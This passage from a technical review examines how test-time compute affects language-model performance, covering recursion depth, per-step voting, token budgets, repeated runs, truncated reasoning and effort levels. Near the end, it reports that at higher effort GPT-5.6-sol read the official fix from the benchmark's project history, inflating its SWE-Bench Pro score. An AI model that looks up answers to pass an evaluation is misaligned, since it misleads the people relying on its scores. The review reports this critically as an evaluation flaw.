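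Zhang and colleagues' later tests suggest that the model matters more than the depth. GPT-5 did as well or better with extra levels on most benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder improved on BrowseComp-Plus at depth 2 but fell from 48% to 26% on OOLONG. Its code often had syntax errors, as did its sub-calls' code at greater depths. It also made redundant calls. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it built a complete list of pairs in its first step, rebuilt the list several times with new sub-calls, then typed out a different, incorrect answer. Its prompt needed an extra line to stop it making thousands of calls for basic tasks. Some of these failures may come from a lack of training on recursive tasks. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of recursive runs from unrelated tasks, the much smaller Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28%.

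### What recursion can compute in principle

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) asked what unlimited recursion depth adds in theory in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their recursive model needs only two commands. "Call" opens a fresh context for a subtask, and "return" closes it and passes back only the answer. The program running the model stores the waiting contexts, so the model only has to read the one it is working in.

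Suppose a context can hold S tokens, enough for the whole problem. A single chain of thought that fits in it can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve in roughly S² steps. A recursive model with the same limit can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in S. A single chain would need an exponentially longer context to do the same.

A small context is enough because each call can handle a very small subproblem. Any computation can be written as a row of memory cells that changes one step at a time, where each cell's content depends on a few neighbouring cells one step earlier. To find a cell's content at step one million, a call needs the original problem, the cell's position and the 20-bit step number. It calls itself to find the contents of the neighbouring cells at the previous step, and those calls do the same for the step before, until the recursion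 reaches the input.

Saving space this way can take much more time. The number of nested contexts may grow as large as the number of steps in the computation, and calls repeat each other's work unless the system stores their answers. If each call needs the values of three cells, going back ten steps takes about 59,000 calls.

The result depends on recursion depth. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve only what a single context could solve by summarising its work and discarding the rest. They place Zhang and colleagues' system among these shallow schemes. The theorem assumes that the problem fits in the context, so it doesn't cover an 11-million-token prompt that a model reads using code. It also shows only that some transformer could follow the procedure without mistakes, not that a trained model would.

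They tested the idea by training three small transformers of the same size on the same 4 × 4 Go positions to judge who wins. One wrote its whole search in a single chain, one erased finished parts and kept summaries, and one used calls and returns.

| | Single chain | With summaries | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search correct, new positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Complete search correct, longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
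| Final verdict correct, new positions | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Longest context read, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

This is a fairer comparison than most, because only the organisation of the search differed. The advantage is large if the whole search has to be right and small if only the verdict counts, since a model can often guess win or lose correctly even when its search is invalid. A second experiment, on logic puzzles, is less informative. A recursive model with 3 billion parameters scored 64% on hard puzzles, while much larger models scored 46% to 53%, but only the recursive model was trained on the method, and guessing would score 50%.

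### Why a longer trace breaks a single chain

The Go results do not show why the single chain did so badly on longer searches. Yang, Li and colleagues investigated this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), using small arithmetic expressions, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1, with only the last digit kept at every step. They trained one transformer on the complete written working. They trained an identical one on the same working divided into separate contexts, so that this second model saw only the current subproblem.

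When the test expressions came from the same source as the training ones, the single chain needed more examples but caught up. Yang and colleagues prove that this should happen, because a transformer that sees the full context can learn to pick out the current subproblem with only modest extra machinery. The results were very different for expressions with longer working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by length of working, relative to the longest in training.

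| Length of working | Recursive | Single chain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 times | 99.6 or more | 99.6 or more |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Because the answers are single digits, the single chain's accuracy was soon close to chance. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, patterns in the full working that happen to predict the answer in training and can be easier to learn than the calculation. To test this, they built training data in which a number from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer, then broke the link in the test data. The single chain gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right on 7.0% of questions. The recursive model, which didn't have that number in its context, was right on 87.3%.

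Isolating a subproblem helps only if the model has trained on similar ones. The recursive model's score fell at the greatest lengths because some subproblems were longer than any in training. The models also had six layers and were trained from scratch, so these results don't show whether a large commercial model relies on similar shortcuts in a long chain.

### How errors add up

A call with a short context can still go wrong, and a long task needs many calls. As on multi-hop questions, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes s steps without a mistake with probability pˢ. With p = 99.9%, that is 90% for a hundred steps, 37% for a thousand, about 0.005% for ten thousand and effectively zero for a million.

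The same applies to a single chain with the same number of steps. According to Yang, Srebro and Li, recursion has a partial advantage here because closing a context discards any faulty working in it, though a wrong answer still returns to the caller.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether a program could stop errors from adding up. The player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier tests had found that reasoning models usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. A single chain cannot solve the 20-disk puzzle, because even at five tokens a move the solution exceeds five million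 tokens.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle its own call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model had to return its move and the new position, and the program passed both to the next call.

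### Voting on every move

A chain of single calls would still fail, so the program sampled several answers for each move until one was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Whichever answer wins has exactly k more votes than the other. Every sequence of votes that ends in the right answer has a mirror image that ends in the wrong one, and the first is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The chance that the vote is right is therefore

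1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right move are 999³ to 1, or nearly a billion to one. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Reliability of one call | No vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Calls that are right 90% of the time would still have about a 98% chance of finishing the task if each step required a lead of eight votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so calls that are 99.9% reliable would need a lead of about five for a trillion steps. Voting at each step catches mistakes before the next step builds on them, unlike voting on a final answer, which the binomial model describes.

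Voting on longer stretches of work is much less efficient, because a long stretch is rarely entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, making m moves per call instead of one multiplies the total cost by 1 / pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the probability that a move is correct. At 99.9% reliability, the factor is about 2.7 for a thousand moves per call and 22,000 for ten thousand.

With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly, using a little over three million answers. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves. The rates hardly changed as they added disks, and some small models made about as few errors as expensive reasoning models. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore the cheapest OpenAI model for the job.

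The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they were not entirely independent. If each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the first two votes should both have been wrong on about one move in the whole puzzle. This happened more often, especially when the program accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The program therefore threw away long or badly formatted answers and sampled again. One move still needed 18 votes because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg. The run would have failed if a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one on even a few moves.

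### Who split up the task

Meyerson and colleagues did the decomposition themselves, deciding what counted as one step, supplying the strategy and working out what each call needed to know. They say they were testing execution, not the ability to work out how to solve a problem. The result also depends on denying the model tools, since a few lines of code solve the puzzle. It shows that cheap, unreliable calls can carry out a very long procedure without error once somebody has written the procedure down. The failures of Zhang and colleagues' recursive model on mathematics without hints suggest that finding a good split is often harder than carrying out the steps.

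In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems itself. Some calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler tasks, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part down to a preset depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, more than a single call in both cases. However, multiplication has a well-known method that appears many times in training data, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split into steps this small, or for which finding the split takes too much computation.

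## One long run, many runs or repeated attempts with frontier models

Meyerson and colleagues could vote on every move because they already knew what the moves were. Most hard tasks for AI agents don't come divided into known steps. Someone with extra tokens can still extend one run, start several, or have the agent submit an answer and then try again.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested all three options. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. They also reused the institute's data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, the newest from April 2026.

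Three of the five main benchmarks give the agent a persistent environment, where file changes carry over from one step to the next: TerminalBench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (bugs in real software) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, with code to help). The other two only require answers. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria.

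### Raising the token cap

Each run on the main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million total tokens. Compaction started when the context passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended once another model judged three submissions in a row equivalent. Each model attempted each task five times with oracle feedback and five times without. With feedback, the run stopped at the first correct answer. Without it, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

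For each benchmark, the table compares the usual budget, or the top of its usual range, with the cap in this study. The last column is a rough conversion that divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
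| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little headroom, but this is true only of SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was improving almost as fast as FrontierMath, and its gain is small only because its usual budget is already close to the cap. Their check of the slopes at the cap found all six models still improving on TerminalBench. The 11.7-point FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to between one and two of the test's 12 problems.

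Very large token budgets also improved results on the cybersecurity tasks. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent breaks into a vulnerable system to find a hidden string, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the other benchmark, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had probably reached its limit, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

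### What newer models did with the tokens

The newer model scored higher at the cap in 14 of the 15 possible pairs on each of FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On HealthBench it did so in 8 of 15, about as many as expected by chance.

Newer models mostly improved by solving more tasks and by solving them more consistently. In a regression by McFadyen and colleagues, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a capture-the-flag task, but it did not clearly use fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

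Newer models also started to succeed at smaller budgets. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, they then gained more from each further increase in budget, so a low budget cap understates their lead. Some of the lead on FrontierMath may come from training data, because these 12 problems are public.

### Submitting again

The next table shows how many points repeated submissions added to the first submission's score, and how many submissions it took to get 90% of that gain.

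| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed, without feedback | Submissions needed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Feedback that an answer is wrong can prompt the model to look for another, and about half of the runs with feedback eventually reached the correct answer.

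The gains without feedback are overstated, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Picking out the correct submission requires the answer key, which the self-correction studies had to remove. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a run's first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

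### Ten short runs or one long one

To compare serial with parallel spending, McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed the ten runs they already had for each task. They fixed a total budget of B tokens and divided it equally among k runs. A run succeeded if it reached its first correct submission within B/k tokens, and a task counted as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeded. If c of the n recorded runs succeeded in time, the chance that a random choice of k runs includes a success is

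1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose that six of ten runs solve a task within 10 million tokens, three within 2 million and one within 1 million. With a total budget of 10 million tokens, one long run scores 60%, five runs of 2 million tokens score 1 − 21/252, or 92%, and ten runs of 1 million score 100%. If no run had solved the task within 1 million tokens, the ten short runs would score zero and the long run would still score 60%.

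The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at each benchmark's cap, averaged over the six models, and the total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
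| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two benchmarks without a persistent environment, where starting again takes little extra work. In the other three, each new run has to explore the files and repeat the setup, so short runs often end before they make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

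This comparison gives one run and ten runs equal token allowances, but the ten runs probably use more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% of runs without feedback and 4% of runs with it used up their tokens. A single run usually gets stuck and leaves much of its 5 million tokens unused, while ten runs can each continue until they get stuck.

Grading errors probably also inflate the HealthBench gain. The differences between the grader's scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, and the grader's scores were about as often too high as too low. Taking the best of ten runs tends to favour answers that the grader overrated, so these errors don't cancel out as McFadyen and colleagues argue, though they would in an average. If the errors were independent, the best of ten equally good answers would score about 0.37 too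 high. The errors cluster by question, so the real effect is smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

### Choosing among the runs

Ten runs with one success are useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gain from repeated runs remains when the system has to choose among them. They gave five inexpensive reasoning models up to four times the token allowance of a single attempt, including the tokens spent on choosing.

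The five models each tried 100 programming problems and together solved 419 of the 500 cases with one attempt. With three attempts, at least one program was correct in 457 cases. But when the model read its three programs and picked one, the score fell to 376, mostly because of cases where the selection call returned nothing usable. Keeping the first program in those cases raised the score to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 without an extra call to the model. Two attempts chosen this way gave 450, so the third attempt added only three.

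The mathematics problems had no examples to run. Across 292 sets of three answers, the model's own choice was right 186 times and a majority vote was right 182 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Judging solutions well without outside checks can take many tokens. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to check its own solutions to competitive programming problems. The system ran 16 threads, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision, and submitted one program. It matched the score that a perfect selector would get from 16 plain attempts, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, compared with 1.6 million for 16 attempts of about 100,000 tokens each.

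Repeated attempts pose a further difficulty for agents, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone. McFadyen and colleagues could give every run its own copy of the environment, which a user often can't do. Yang and colleagues had agents draft several plans and carry out only one, which lowered the average score by 4 to 5 points on 160 office-style tasks. The result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps, because runs failed at some stage of the procedure on 117 tasks for one model and 159 for another, often before taking any action.

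### When accuracy-cost curves cross

The ranking of two systems can depend on the token budget, because systems gain from extra tokens at different rates. Suppose system A solves 40% of tasks with 10,000 tokens and gains 5 percentage points from every tenfold increase, while system B starts at 20% and gains 15. A leads until both reach 50% at 1 million tokens, and B leads above that.

| Tokens per task | System A | System B |
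|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 35% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 55% | 65% |

System A correctly scores 10 points higher than system B on a benchmark that allows 100,000 tokens, and 10 points lower on one that allows 10 million. A reader who sees the full curve of score against token budget can find the crossover at 1 million tokens and choose a system for their own budget.

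*The Coupling Tax* contains a real example. The model that scored 56.9% on GSM8K with a 512-token cap scored 93.1% under the same cap with its thinking mode off. The thinking mode caught up at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153. Under the smaller cap, only 37.4% of the thinking chains finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the 62.6% that broke off, 31.8% were correct, so

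0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

Which approach is cheaper also depends on model prices. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of Yang and colleagues' 60 problems with three attempts and a choice among them, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the price, the smaller Flash model was cheaper than Opus.

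### Chains that stop too early

Cutting a chain of thought short can lower accuracy more than skipping it entirely. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then restricted them to between 10% and 70% of that amount. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. When prompted to answer without reasoning, it solved 53%. Grok 4.1's accuracy hardly fell, and it solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens. These percentages fit a set of 30 problems, which would make DeepSeek's 36-point gap 11 problems.

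Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that many of the chains ended before they reached an answer. The no-reasoning condition also relied on a prompt asking the model not to reason, and Ariel and colleagues found that models often reason despite such requests.

Unfinished chains seem to contain useful work. *The Coupling Tax* describes a method that passes an unfinished chain to a separate call, which writes the answer. On MATH-500, this scored 74.0%, against 71.0% when the chain and the answer shared a cap of 4,096 tokens, though the difference could be chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) stopped models after 1,500 tokens of reasoning. They scored 71.7% when they had to answer immediately and 75.8% when a second model read the unfinished chain and answered. The second model could answer many of the questions without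 any chain, so some of the gain may come from its own ability.

### Longer thinking against more chains

*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with other ways of using the same thinking budget, testing three small reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The table shows percentage scores averaged over the six combinations of model and year. In the last column, the model writes five answers and a sixth call combines them.

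| Thinking tokens in total | One chain | Vote over three chains | Feedback and one revision | Five answers and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| 12,000 | 51.7 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| 24,000 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 55.0 |

The results support the paper's title only in the last row. A single chain led at 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, then levelled off while the other methods caught up. A version with three answers and a summary did best at 24,000 tokens, with 58.3%. Chance could explain a lead of a few points, because the scores are based on only 30 problems for 2024 and 15 for 2025. The program also made the model continue whenever it stopped short of the token budget, so the budgets were minimums and actual use may have been higher.

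Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, also found an advantage for continuing one line of work. In their sequential method, each call reads the previous reasoning and improves on it. Their parallel method takes a vote among the same number of independent chains. With both limited to 4,096 tokens per call, the sequential method won 43 of 45 comparisons on five open models. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the sequential method should replace voting as the default.

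The limit per call probably explains much of this result. The average lead was 18.6 points on AIME problems, which need long solutions, and 4.5 points on graduate-level science questions. An independent chain that needs 6,000 tokens never finishes, however many chains are run, while the sequential method can continue from where the last call stopped. On easier problems, most of which fitted into one call, Mirzaei found that voting did better than revision. The token match also doesn't count the input that each sequential call has to process again.

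In other tests at similar cost, neither approach won consistently. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning against eight attempts without it on programming problems, using public tests to pick among the eight. On MBPP+, the eight attempts scored within 0.2 points of the single attempt and took less than half the time. On HumanEval+, the single attempt scored 1.3 points higher and was faster. On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher and took about as long.

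*Parallel-Probe* (2026) shows that accuracy at a fixed total token budget also depends on the number and length of the chains. The majority answer usually settled well before the longest chain finished, so a vote could often stop early. In *SPIRAL*, a single chain eventually stopped improving as its budget grew, while voting kept improving for longer. Voting needed at least 64,000 tokens in that experiment because it used at least four chains of up to 16,000 tokens each.

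### Paying for more effort

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the effort levels of eight models. Higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed on some that lower effort had solved. On Terminal-Bench, moving GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort gained five tasks and lost eight, so the total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per level, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that such reversals happen about as often as expected by chance.

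The extra cost is easier to establish. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort. Across all models and benchmarks, the largest gap between the highest and lowest levels was 42-fold. Part of the increase comes from longer runs, in which the model keeps rereading a growing history. For the same reason, switching reasoning off can cost more than low effort. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

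Higher effort can also raise a coding score by making a model more likely to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment includes the project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Studies that leave the history in place may therefore overstate how much extra effort improves programming.

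Extra thinking can lower a model's score when its steps are limited. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, high effort improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its 20 steps.

Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. This matched or beat the accuracy of the top setting on every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. The accuracy result is unsurprising, since the procedure gets several attempts with oracle feedback and tries the top setting if the lower ones fail. The lower cost is more useful, but it depends on a reliable check. Without one, the user has to choose a level in advance, and the models could not reliably choose one from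 the task description.
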